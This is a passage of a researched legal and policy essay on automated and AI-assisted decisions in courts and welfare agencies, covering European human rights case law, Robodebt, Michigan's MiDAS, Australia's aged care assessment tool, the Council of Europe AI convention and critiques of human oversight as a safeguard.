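Article 6 gives more support to a litigant's demand to see an AI output. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a lower court had sent the Swiss Federal Court a page of comments on an appeal without showing them to the appellant. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, even though the comments came from a court and not from the appellant's opponent, because parties must be able to know and answer all evidence and observations meant to influence the decision.

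An AI output also comes from neither party. The same rule applies if the output is more like a submission to the court than like the judge's own notes, which remain private. No ruling appears to have settled which it resembles more. A workable test would be whether the output adds a fact or source that the parties have not had a chance to discuss.

Camacho describes two cases that show the difference. In Pereira, Colombia, a court dealing with a fatal traffic accident asked ChatGPT to convert the victim's blood alcohol level into glasses of wine, beer or aguardiente, and copied the answer into its ruling without consulting an expert. The estimate supported the theory that the victim might have caused his own death, so the parties should have been able to dispute it before the court relied on it. In Peru, a judge used ChatGPT to divide a child's maintenance costs between the parents in proportion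 to their incomes. If the judgment states both incomes and the total cost, either parent can check the result with a calculator.

Parties may also want a say in what a program searches for. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), prosecutors had used software to sift a vast collection of data from a failed bank. The Court considered it an important safeguard to let the defence help set the criteria for relevance, but held that the lack of access to the data had not itself breached Article 6. One could argue by the same reasoning that both parties should be able to comment when a court's own software selects the documents a judge reads, but the judgment concerned a prosecutor's search.

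The Court was stricter in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), where a conviction rested decisively on data about the use of an encrypted messaging app. It found a violation of Article 6 because the defendant had not had full and timely access to the data and the Turkish courts had not addressed vital questions about it. A litigant who suspects that an AI output decided her case can therefore ask for the material and raise a specific objection to it. Courts must reply specifically to arguments that are decisive for the outcome, though they do not have to reply to every argument.

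### Having the tool left out

No court appears to have enforced the right to object in the CEPEJ charter, and Article 6 offers little help. In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), the Court accepted that a state may require lawyers to file certain cases electronically. It found a violation only because France's highest civil court had rejected a paper application for which the online form had no suitable category. By analogy, a litigant probably could not refuse an AI tool merely because she prefers traditional methods, but would have to show that it made the proceedings unfair.

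A right to object would also be difficult to apply once a judge has read the output, because she cannot forget a summary or a proposed sum. The court would have to give the case to another judge, and litigants might then object just to get rid of a judge they dislike. An objection works better before any system has processed the file, so litigants need early notice. The court should define what the objection covers. It can feasibly exclude a program that assesses witnesses, but a judge barred from using every search engine that uses AI might be unable to do legal research.

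Some laws ban certain uses of automation outright, so litigants do not have to object to them. In France, a judicial decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may not be based on automated processing that evaluates aspects of their personality. Brazil's Resolution 615 prohibits courts from using systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as part of the reasoning for a decision. It also bans ranking people by their behaviour or social situation to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible. These bans protect defendants who would never have known there was anything to object to, but they still depend on someone discovering a violation.

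### The argument for a human judge

Article 6 does not expressly require the members of a tribunal to be human. In *Why a Human Court?*, an essay written when the EU AI Act was still a draft, Marcin Górski derives that requirement from the idea of fairness.

He does not think independence is the obstacle. A government could influence an AI judge through its training data, but it can also influence human judges through appointments, and safeguards are possible against both. He suggests that AI could be more transparent, because experts can examine a dataset but not a judge's mind. This is too optimistic about commercial systems, whose owners often keep the data secret. In *Loomis*, the company did not even disclose how its program weighed the answers.

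Górski bases his main argument on the European Court's position that a trial is fair only if the parties' submissions are "truly 'heard', that is to say, properly examined by the tribunal". He treats this as a separate duty from giving adequate reasons, so a court could write a fluent judgment and still fail to examine the case. He argues that AI cannot properly examine a case for three reasons. It does not understand changing social attitudes well enough to judge, for example, whether harsh criticism goes beyond what people accept as exaggeration. It cannot weigh varied and unpredictable evidence as a whole. It also cannot recognize when courts should step in because parliament or the government has failed.

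The first two reasons depend on how well the technology works. Language models have become far better at interpreting tone and connecting pieces of evidence since Górski wrote, so a right based on their incompetence would weaken as they improve. The third reason is more durable because it also concerns authority. Even if a model could tell exactly when a court should overrule a minister, citizens could still ask who gave it that power. Belli and colleagues raise a similar concern about human judges who rely on software from private companies. If a supreme court takes core parts of its reasoning from such a system, people may doubt the court's legitimacy even though a justice signs every decision.

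Case law on immediacy, the principle that the judge who decides a criminal case should have heard the evidence, offers further support. In *Cutean v. Romania* (2014), none of the judges who had originally heard the defendant and the witnesses decided the case, and the Court held that transcripts could not make up for this. In *Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia* (2017), it found a violation because judges who had not taken part in the trials wrote the reasons for the verdicts. Using a language model to draft reasons from a transcript raises a similar problem. A defender of AI judges could reply that a model can process live video of every witness. The Court would then have to decide whether immediacy protects the accuracy of the judge's observations or the defendant's chance to face the person who will decide.

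### The argument for automated decisions with a full appeal

Opponents of a right to a human judge question whether it matters who or what does the reasoning, as long as the reasoning is good. The American law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that if an AI system writes opinions as persuasive as those of good human judges, we should in principle accept it as a judge.

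This view could build on the rule about full jurisdiction under the Convention. A body that does not meet the standards of Article 6, such as a professional disciplinary board, may decide first if a court that does meet them can then re-examine both the facts and the law. By the same argument, a program could make the first decision if it gives reasons and anyone who disagrees can go to a judge.

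The analogy is weaker for criminal courts. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), an investigating judge had later sat on the trial court in the same case. Belgium argued that the appeal had cured any defect, but the Court refused to extend the rule to an ordinary criminal court, which must itself meet Article 6 from the start. A state could therefore defend automated parking fines more easily than an automated criminal court, provided the fines were open to a full appeal.

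A language model can also produce plausible reasons that do not describe how it reached its result. Human judges rationalise too, but other people can question them and hold them responsible. An appeal judge can correct many errors by checking whether the stated reasons support the result, but she cannot tell from the text alone whether the program considered the losing party's argument.

### An unpaid invoice and a detention hearing

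Suppose a company claims €480 for a delivery and the customer does not respond. The EU's procedure for cross-border payment orders already allows a court to examine such a claim automatically. The court must tell the customer in the order that it relied on the company's information without verifying it. The customer can then oppose the order within 30 days without giving reasons, in which case the claim normally continues in ordinary civil proceedings.

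This procedure is compatible with both positions. Górski himself makes an exception for undisputed invoices, because there is no conflicting evidence to examine, and the customer can get a human judge by submitting one form. The procedure's weak point is that it treats silence as agreement. If the order goes to an old address, an automated court will enforce a debt that the customer might have disputed. Reliable service of documents and a way to reopen the case protect the customer better than having a judge sign the unopposed order.

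Article 5(3) of the Convention, which covers detention hearings, comes much closer to an express right to a human decision-maker than anything in Article 6. It requires the authorities to bring an arrested suspect promptly before a judge or another officer with judicial power. In *Schiesser v. Switzerland* (1979), the Court held that this officer must personally hear the suspect, review the circumstances for and against detention, and release the suspect if there is no legal reason to detain them.

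A full appeal also helps the detained person less than it helps the customer. The customer can get his €480 back with interest, but the suspect cannot get back a week in a cell, and may not get back a job lost because of it. An automated order with an appeal would impose this harm before the human hearing. A human hearing may be superficial, as supporters of automation can object, and the bail hearings in the large American study were very short. This is a good argument for longer hearings, and perhaps for using software to flag people whom the judge should release, but it does not justify letting software order detention.

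Brazil's rules do not allow automated court orders. Tribuna de Minas reported that the CNJ member who supervised Resolution 615 promised that nobody would be judged by a robot. The resolution requires the judge to review any AI draft but sets no minimum time for that review.

### Online platforms and the way to a judge

Online dispute resolution lets people negotiate, mediate or receive a proposed settlement through a website. It can help litigants with small claims who could not afford a lawyer or a day off work. But it can also keep them from reaching a judge, even if no one refuses them a hearing.

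A tenant might use a settlement platform to get her €900 deposit back. The platform offers €600 and shows a large accept button and a message that the offer expires in 48 hours. To reach the court, she has to open a menu, choose a legal category she doesn't understand and enter a card number for the fee. The information on fee exemptions is on another page. She accepts, and the case enters the statistics as a voluntary settlement. If the platform bases future offers on past settlements, its offers to tenants in her position will reflect the €600 she accepted, even though a judge might have awarded them the full amount.

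In *Alassini* (2010), a case about Italian telephone customers, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a state may require people to try an out-of-court settlement before they sue. But the procedure must not produce a binding decision, substantially delay a court case or be accessible only online. It must also suspend limitation periods, allow urgent interim measures and cost little or nothing. These conditions would rule out a compulsory platform with no offline route, but they do not cover design features such as the size of a button or a false sense of urgency.

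The two human rights cases on digital access partly fill this gap. In *Xavier Lucas*, the missing category was a design fault, and the Court treated it as an obstacle to justice. In *Farcaş and Others v. Romania* (2018), creditors of an insolvent company had no internet access and could not afford the printed bulletin in which the court published its documents. The Court found that their right of access had become illusory. The tenant could argue by analogy that her route to a judge exists only in theory, though her case would be harder because she clicked "accept".

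French law protects the tenant at an earlier stage. Online conciliation, mediation and arbitration services may not rely solely on algorithmic or automated processing of personal data. If they use it at all, they must tell the parties explicitly and obtain their express consent. These requirements are close to the notice and objection in the CEPEJ charter, but they have legal force. However, if the tenant has to tick a consent box to get her €600, she will probably do so without reading it. The platform should therefore show the court option on the same screen as the offer, with the fee, the likely waiting time and any exemption.

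### Do people consider an AI judge fair?

Experiments confirm that most people prefer a human judge, but the preference depends on the case and the procedure. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,822 participants in total. Participants recognised that an algorithmic judge would be faster and cheaper, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to bring a case before one. They trusted the algorithm less in emotionally complex cases than in simple or technically complex ones, which fits the contrast between the invoice and the detention hearing.

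*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether better procedure reduces the difference in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. In two experiments, participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the litigant a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. In some comparisons, participants considered the AI proceedings no less fair than human ones. An AI court that holds hearings and explains its decisions may be rated as fair as a human court that does neither, but this does not mean the two would be rated equally under the same procedure.

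Participants' preference for human judges had more to do with expected accuracy and thorough consideration than with whether the litigant could speak or the judge would understand her. They shared Górski's concern about proper examination, but their preference could therefore fade if they came to believe that AI examines cases more carefully than an overworked judge.

Participants in both studies rated hypothetical judges and had no deposit or freedom at stake. They answered before more than a billion people began using AI, so attitudes may have changed in either direction. A hearing before an AI judge can make a procedure feel fairer even if nothing the litigant says affects the result. A court that tests such a system should therefore also change a decisive fact in what the litigant says and check whether the decision changes.

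## How can a person get a wrong automated decision changed?

A person who finds a mistake in an automated decision still has to convince someone who can correct it, often while the agency is already collecting the disputed debt. Between 2015 and 2019, hundreds of thousands of Australians received debt notices under the government's Robodebt scheme. They could ask for an internal review and appeal to a tribunal. Many tribunal members ruled in their favour, but the scheme continued for more than four years.

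### How Robodebt produced debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because that fortnight's payment depends on what they earned. The tax office separately receives income figures from employers, which at that time were often only annual totals. The Department of Human Services had compared the two records for years, and its staff investigated mismatches, for example by asking an employer for payslips.

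From 2015 the department left this work to the recipient. It wrote to her about the mismatch and asked her to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If she did not reply, or could not produce old payslips, a computer program spread her yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights and recalculated her benefit. The department then demanded the difference as a debt, often with a 10 percent fee on top.

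This reversed the burden of proof. The department would ordinarily have had to show that it had overpaid her, but now she owed the money unless she could show that it had not. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11. Somebody who received a letter in 2016 might therefore have needed payslips from six years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. The change also made it easier to accuse people. Staff had looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the program started about 20,000 a week at its peak.

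### A debt created by averaging

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on a benefit. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. She correctly reports that she has no income, so she receives the full amount.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
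|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $500 | $500 |
| Correct cut in benefit | No benefit paid | $0 |
| Cut in benefit after averaging | No benefit paid | $175 |

The tax record shows $13,000 for the year, an average of $500 for each of the 26 fortnights. That is $350 above the threshold, so the program cuts her benefit by $175 for each of the 13 fortnights she received it. The department demands the total of $2,275, although she owes nothing.

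Averaging can also understate real debts. If she had earned the same $13,000 while on benefit and not reported it, her benefit should have been cut by $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 in total, but the program would still have calculated a debt of $2,275. The yearly total is the same in both cases, so no formula could tell them apart without information about when she earned the money.

Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings barely change. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits were unlikely to have such steady earnings, particularly students, because Australia's tax and academic years do not coincide. A student who works full time until January and starts a course in February has a year much like the one in the example.

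### Why the warnings did not stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not comply with the law. The government went ahead without changing the law. APRA notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined it in 2017 but did not decide whether averaging was lawful. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz concluded in a draft opinion that the department could not base a debt on averaging alone, but the department never asked for a final version.

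Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to numerous individual cases in which the lower tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected the department's use of income averaging. The department did not appeal to the higher tier, which publishes its decisions. Because the lower tier sat in private, other recipients and their advisers rarely learned that challenges to averaging had succeeded, and the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

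Getting a court to rule was also difficult. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019, but the department reduced her debt to zero before the hearing, which left the court with nothing to decide. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken, then brought a second case. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and days later it conceded Amato's case. The Federal Court declared the demand against her invalid on 27 November, with the government's consent.

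In August 2022, a new government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. In its July 2023 report, the commission concluded that averaging, as the department had used it, was neither accurate nor lawful, according to the library record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints in part, Holmes calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

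### Refunds and compensation

Under Robodebt, the department wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or about $2,000 each. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives a higher figure of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, because it includes debts that had not yet been paid.

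The government and the victims reached a settlement in 2020 that newspapers usually value at $1.2 billion. Most of this was refunds of money the department had wrongly taken and the cancellation of debts that did not exist. Compensation made up $112 million, an average of less than $300 per person for years of worry and, in some cases, visits from debt collectors.

After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew, victims reopened the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. About 125,000 people stand to benefit, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, so payments would average $3,800 each. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed a law on these payments in September 2026, a week after it was introduced. The law exempts the payments from tax and from the income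 tests for benefits. Without the exemption, victims still on benefits could have had them cut for receiving compensation for an earlier wrong cut.

People who are not part of a class action depend on schemes that let agencies choose whether to compensate them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (March 2026) criticised how agencies run these schemes and made five recommendations. A claimant who gets a debt cancelled on appeal may therefore still bear the cost of a missed rent payment or a loan she took out to pay the debt.

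### Notice, reasons and data

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud without staff review. When records did not match, the system sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking after finding work. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could record fraud by default, with a penalty of four times the disputed benefit plus interest. They then had 30 days to appeal, but some people only found out after the deadline, when the state took their wages or tax refunds. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of these automated findings and withdrew 93 percent.

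An agency should therefore not treat a person's failure to reply as an admission. Before it records a debt, it should try to reach the person in more than one way, such as by letter and phone as well as by online message. The appeal period should start on the day the person learns of the decision. These steps cost money and delay the collection of genuine debts, but the Michigan agency had to pay to re-examine thousands of files anyway.

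To get a wrong automated decision changed, a person needs the reasons for it and the data behind it. The early Robodebt letters did not make clear to a recipient that the program would average her income if she did not correct it, and they omitted the phone number of the team that handled these cases. She could have answered the question "In which fortnights did you earn this money?" far more easily than a request to confirm a yearly total that was correct.

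### Collecting money during the dispute

If an agency deducts a disputed debt from a claimant's benefit, she may lose her flat before she wins her appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments, because an eligible person could otherwise have nothing to live on while she waits for a decision. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court did not require a hearing before the government ends disability benefits, which do not depend on financial need. It told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards, and their cost to the government.

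A known flaw in a program changes that balance, because the risk of error is no longer small. Suppose 1,000 people dispute debts of $2,000 each and 600 of them are right. If the agency waits for the outcome, it collects $800,000 later, and it may not recover all of it because some of the 400 who owe money may have spent it by then. If it does not wait, it takes $1.2 million from people who owe nothing. But a government can withstand a late payment more easily than a person on benefits can withstand a wrong deduction. For ordinary disputes, the agency could at least suspend recovery until the internal review is complete.

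### Who has to prove the debt

The state can reasonably ask an applicant to prove her income, because she has the documents and wants the money. When it demands money back years later, the state is making the claim and may have better access to the evidence. The Australian department had legal powers to get records from employers and banks. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled on this basis that the department has to establish a debt, that the recipient does not have to disprove it, and that an average is not enough to establish one.

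A fair rule would have the agency first produce evidence for the fortnights in dispute and then ask for an answer from the recipient, who may be the only one who knows about, say, a cash job. Officials could object that asking employers about every mismatch would cost more than many of the debts are worth. That is a reason to drop small claims, but it doesn't show that a poorly supported debt is owed. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office with each pay run, so the department can usually get the dates it lacked in 2016.

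### A reviewer who can change the result

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents received notices and appealed, and judges often heard their cases, but for years the judges did not think the law let them help. The tax authority paid an allowance towards childcare, and parents paid the rest. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. For example, a parent who received €10,000 and could prove she had paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share had to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could set the allowance in proportion to what the parent had paid. More accurate software would not have helped these parents, because the authority was applying its rule as intended.

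In Australia, the dispute over reviewers' powers now concerns care for older people. Since 1 November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government-funded care they receive at home. A trained assessor collects information on a person's health, mobility and circumstances, and an algorithm turns it into a funding classification. The assessor can change the information entered but not the resulting classification, even if she thinks it is clinically wrong. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early official guidance had promised an override, but that the department removed it before launch.

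In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the health department had run the system unreasonably, and recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were correct, or how often people received a wrong one. However, the industry body Ageing Australia had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. In June the government created a separate pathway for people with motor neurone disease because the tool had repeatedly missed how urgent their cases were.

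The Senate voted in July 2026 to let assessors overturn the tool's results when it underestimates a person's needs. The government instead legislated a narrower route, due to start on 11 January 2027. An assessor will be able to advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions, and that person will get an alternative assessment if a department official agrees. *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (The Weekly Times, 2026) reports the minister, Sam Rae, as arguing that there has "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. He also says the median wait for an assessment has fallen below a month, from as long as ten months.

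Rae's first argument confuses gathering the facts with deciding what follows from them. An assessor who accurately records that a man can no longer swallow safely cannot control how much weight the algorithm gives that fact. The department's argument about consistency is better. Funding is limited, and assessors with full discretion might give similar people different amounts. The American bail study also showed that people who override an algorithm often make the results worse. But a review at the person's request differs from a general freedom to override. The reviewer looks at one disputed result, the person can add facts, and the department can publish the reasons for each change and compare them.

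### How many people appeal, and how many win

The department received 989 requests to review the tool's decisions in about seven months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. Liao gives the outcomes of the 606 requests the department had dealt with by early June 2026.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
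| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |

Officials changed the decision in 22 percent of all 606 requests, and in 59 percent of the 224 requests where they either affirmed or changed it. The higher figure is a better guide for somebody deciding whether to persist. Neither figure measures the tool's error rate, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review. More than a third of people withdrew, and the figures do not show whether they had received what they wanted, given up or died.

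Very few people asked. Rae expects about half a million assessments this year, so 989 requests in seven months would be roughly one for every 300 assessments. Like a low opt-out rate, this does not show that everyone else was satisfied, since some people may have been too ill to contest the result.

Each obstacle to getting a review reduces the number of mistakes that appeals correct. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions, each affecting one person. Of those people, 800 notice the letter in time, 400 understand what is wrong, 100 ask for a review and 60 win. The agency can truthfully report that most appeals succeed, even though 940 people still have the wrong result.

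Help with the case could get more people past these obstacles, although the evidence that it helps them win is mixed. Hazel and Yvette Genn studied British tribunals in the 1980s and estimated that a skilled representative raised the chance of success in social security appeals from 30 to 48 percent. But representatives may choose stronger cases, and statistical controls cannot fully remove that effect. James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak avoided this problem with a randomised trial of unemployment benefit appeals in Massachusetts, published in 2012. Of the claimants whom a student legal clinic offered to represent, 76 percent won, compared with 72 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the offer also delayed the cases.

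About half of the claimants who were not offered representation found it elsewhere, so the trial is weak evidence about people with no help at all. Everyone in the trial had also already reached an appeal. Advisers may do more good earlier, by explaining to a claimant that her letter contains a mistake and that she has two weeks left to act. They can also choose cases that matter to other people. The public legal service Victoria Legal Aid represented both Masterton and Amato, so when the department dropped Masterton's debt, the service's lawyers could bring the same argument again for Amato.

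### Correcting the same error in other files

When an agency loses an appeal because of a faulty rule, it knows the rule has probably produced other wrong decisions. Under Robodebt, the department corrected the successful appellant's debt and left other people's debts uncorrected until 2020. A better procedure would have the reviewer record whether the mistake came from one person's data or from the program. If it came from the program, the agency should suspend the rule, then find and correct every file the rule affected without waiting for people to ask. In the example with 1,000 wrong decisions, one successful appeal could then get all of them corrected.

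An automated decision may also be wrong because nobody updated the system when the law changed. Another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or do not look for work. Parliament had changed the law so that officials had to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the system still cancelled 964 people's payments automatically between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025). The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) highlights the Ombudsman's advice that agencies keep testing whether such systems follow current law.

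The government suspended the harshest of these penalties, then announced that they would resume in late October 2026, more than two years after the first suspensions. Brookes (2026), in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, reports that the employment department promised IT changes and better guidance and training. Advocates say the department has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions. The department could answer them by rerunning the 964 cancelled cases through the new system and publishing how many it would still cancel.

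### Australia's rules in late 2026

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said affected people should have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the aged care tool met neither recommendation. The department had published information about the classification algorithm earlier that month, but it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

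By early December 2026, Australia still had no such framework. The Attorney-General's Department held a consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 and published the results in *Automated decision-making reform* in August 2025. In July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission's report, ministers promised in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* to "develop a framework" for federal agencies, but they gave no date for a bill.

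Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks before they automate, tell people about automated decisions and explain them, and let humans override the system in high-risk uses. The bill would generally prohibit agencies from automating discretionary judgements, create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit systems. It would apply to automation in general, so it would cover simple arithmetic like Robodebt's. In her announcement, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney objects that the government's aged care fix covers only one programme and does nothing to prevent the same problem in disability support or other benefits. Her bill is still before parliament, and private members' bills seldom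 pass without government support.

Two smaller changes are in place or about to start. Since March 2026, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel has warned officials who commission legislation that Senate committees will check whether a bill would let a computer exercise discretion or apply preset criteria too rigidly (*Instructor Guidance Note*, 2026). This may improve future laws but does not affect existing systems. From 10 December 2026, organisations must also describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains. Like British transparency records, these policies describe a program but not what it did in a particular person's case.

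Britain has safeguards for fully automated decisions, but an Australian benefit claimant has no general right to have a person reconsider an automated result. She can use the ordinary routes of review and appeal, the same kind that Robodebt's victims had.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

An international treaty could eventually require countries to offer better remedies. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Unlike the CEPEJ charter, it will bind the states that ratify it. Two articles deal with challenges to AI decisions:

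- Article 14 obliges each party to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems, to the extent that its international obligations already require remedies.
- Parties must also ensure that authorities document systems that could significantly affect human rights. Authorised bodies must receive this information, as must affected people where appropriate. It must be sufficient for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed" and, where relevant, the use of the system itself. They must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.
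- Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards wherever an AI system significantly affects human rights. Parties must also seek to ensure, as the context requires, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human.

The words "substantially informed" extend this right to decision support, which Article 22 of the GDPR mostly leaves out. The explanatory report gives human review before or after a decision as an example of an Article 15 safeguard. But neither article requires an agency to stop collecting money during a dispute, prove the debt itself or correct other people's files. Phrases such as "where appropriate" also leave governments much freedom. A claimant could not take a complaint under the convention to an international court and would have to rely on her own country's implementation of it.

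As far as public records show, the convention is not yet in force for anyone. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and then takes effect after a three-month waiting period, according to the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, which counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Albania became the 21st signatory in June (Council of Europe, 2026), but only ratifications count towards entry into force. In mid-2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gave no date of entry into force, even for the EU, and did not list Australia among the signatories.

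Once the convention takes effect, it will bind the EU and, through EU law, its member states in the areas the EU is responsible for. It will cover public authorities in every party, but each party can choose how to deal with private companies. Ukraine, for example, has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" for them. A scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the convention, which, like the EU AI Act, is not aimed at software that only follows rules written by people. Dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule, so people with debts wrongly calculated by averaging would still depend on national laws that cover every kind of automated decision.

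## Should individuals carry the burden of control?

Explanations, opt-outs and appeals all require the affected person to act. She has to read the decision letter, spot the mistake, find evidence and meet a deadline, while the agency that made the mistake can wait to see whether she does. Critics of these individual rights object that they move the work of checking a system from the institution that runs it to people with much less time, money and expertise.

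Edwards and Veale raised this objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, shortly before the GDPR took effect. They compare explanations with consent on websites. A visitor ticks a box under a privacy policy that she hasn't read and cannot negotiate, and the company then treats its use of her data as her choice. An agency could similarly defend a bad system by pointing out that everyone was free to ask how it worked. Edwards and Veale call this a "transparency fallacy". They think it may be worse than the problem with consent, because an explanation of a machine learning model may be useless even to somebody with the time and skill to study it. In a sequel, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they warn of an "illusion of remedy".

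Data protection law gives rights to individuals, but the harm often comes from how a model classifies a group. For example, a model might learn from past files to treat people in shared flats as likely fraudsters. If one tenant has her data erased from the training files, the model will hardly change, because it learned the pattern from thousands of other people's data. They would all have to ask for erasure too, and they don't know each other.

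In Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, Victoria Collins, a British Liberal Democrat MP, says the burden of identifying and challenging harmful AI "must not fall on individual members of the public". She says it should fall on the government and its industry partners.

### How many errors appeals can correct

A hypothetical agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 5 percent of them wrong. If a tenth of the 5,000 people affected appeal and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, the appeals correct 400 errors and leave the other 4,600 in place.

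| Change | Errors made | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 400 | 4,600 |
| Everyone who appeals a wrong decision wins | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 5,000 | 800 | 4,200 |
| The error rate falls to 4 percent | 4,000 | 320 | 3,680 |

The agency helps more people by getting one more decision in a hundred right than by doubling the number of appeals, and it does so without requiring them to appeal.

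The totals also don't show who benefits. Half of the 5,000 people might have an adviser or a confident relative. If 16 percent of that half appeal and only 4 percent of the other half do, there are still 500 appeals. At the same success rate, 320 of the corrections go to people with help and 80 to people without it.

### Green: oversight can protect a bad system

An agency might answer that its own staff check the results, so claimants don't have to. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this promise can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment in American criminal justice and child welfare. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress officials' discretion, and the most demanding require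 meaningful human input. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that human oversight works.

Green concludes from the research that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. That is a little too sweeping, since child welfare workers in Allegheny County did notice some faulty scores. He also argues that the promise of a human check reassures legislators and the public, who may then accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. This argument holds even where reviewers catch some mistakes. Green says that if a tool is safe only when officials override it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

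He finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. Wisconsin's highest court wanted risk scores to improve sentencing, which they can do only by changing some sentences, yet it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

Human oversight can also shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". He had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. He and the suppliers had chosen to use it, but the police disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm for its precision, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

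Green would put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify a system for high-stakes decisions in writing before adopting it. He would ban some uses, such as face recognition by the police, however accurate they are. For other uses, whether and how to use an algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A well-tested program could calculate a fixed child allowance almost alone, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If an unproven model predicts which children the state should take from their parents, people should decide without it.

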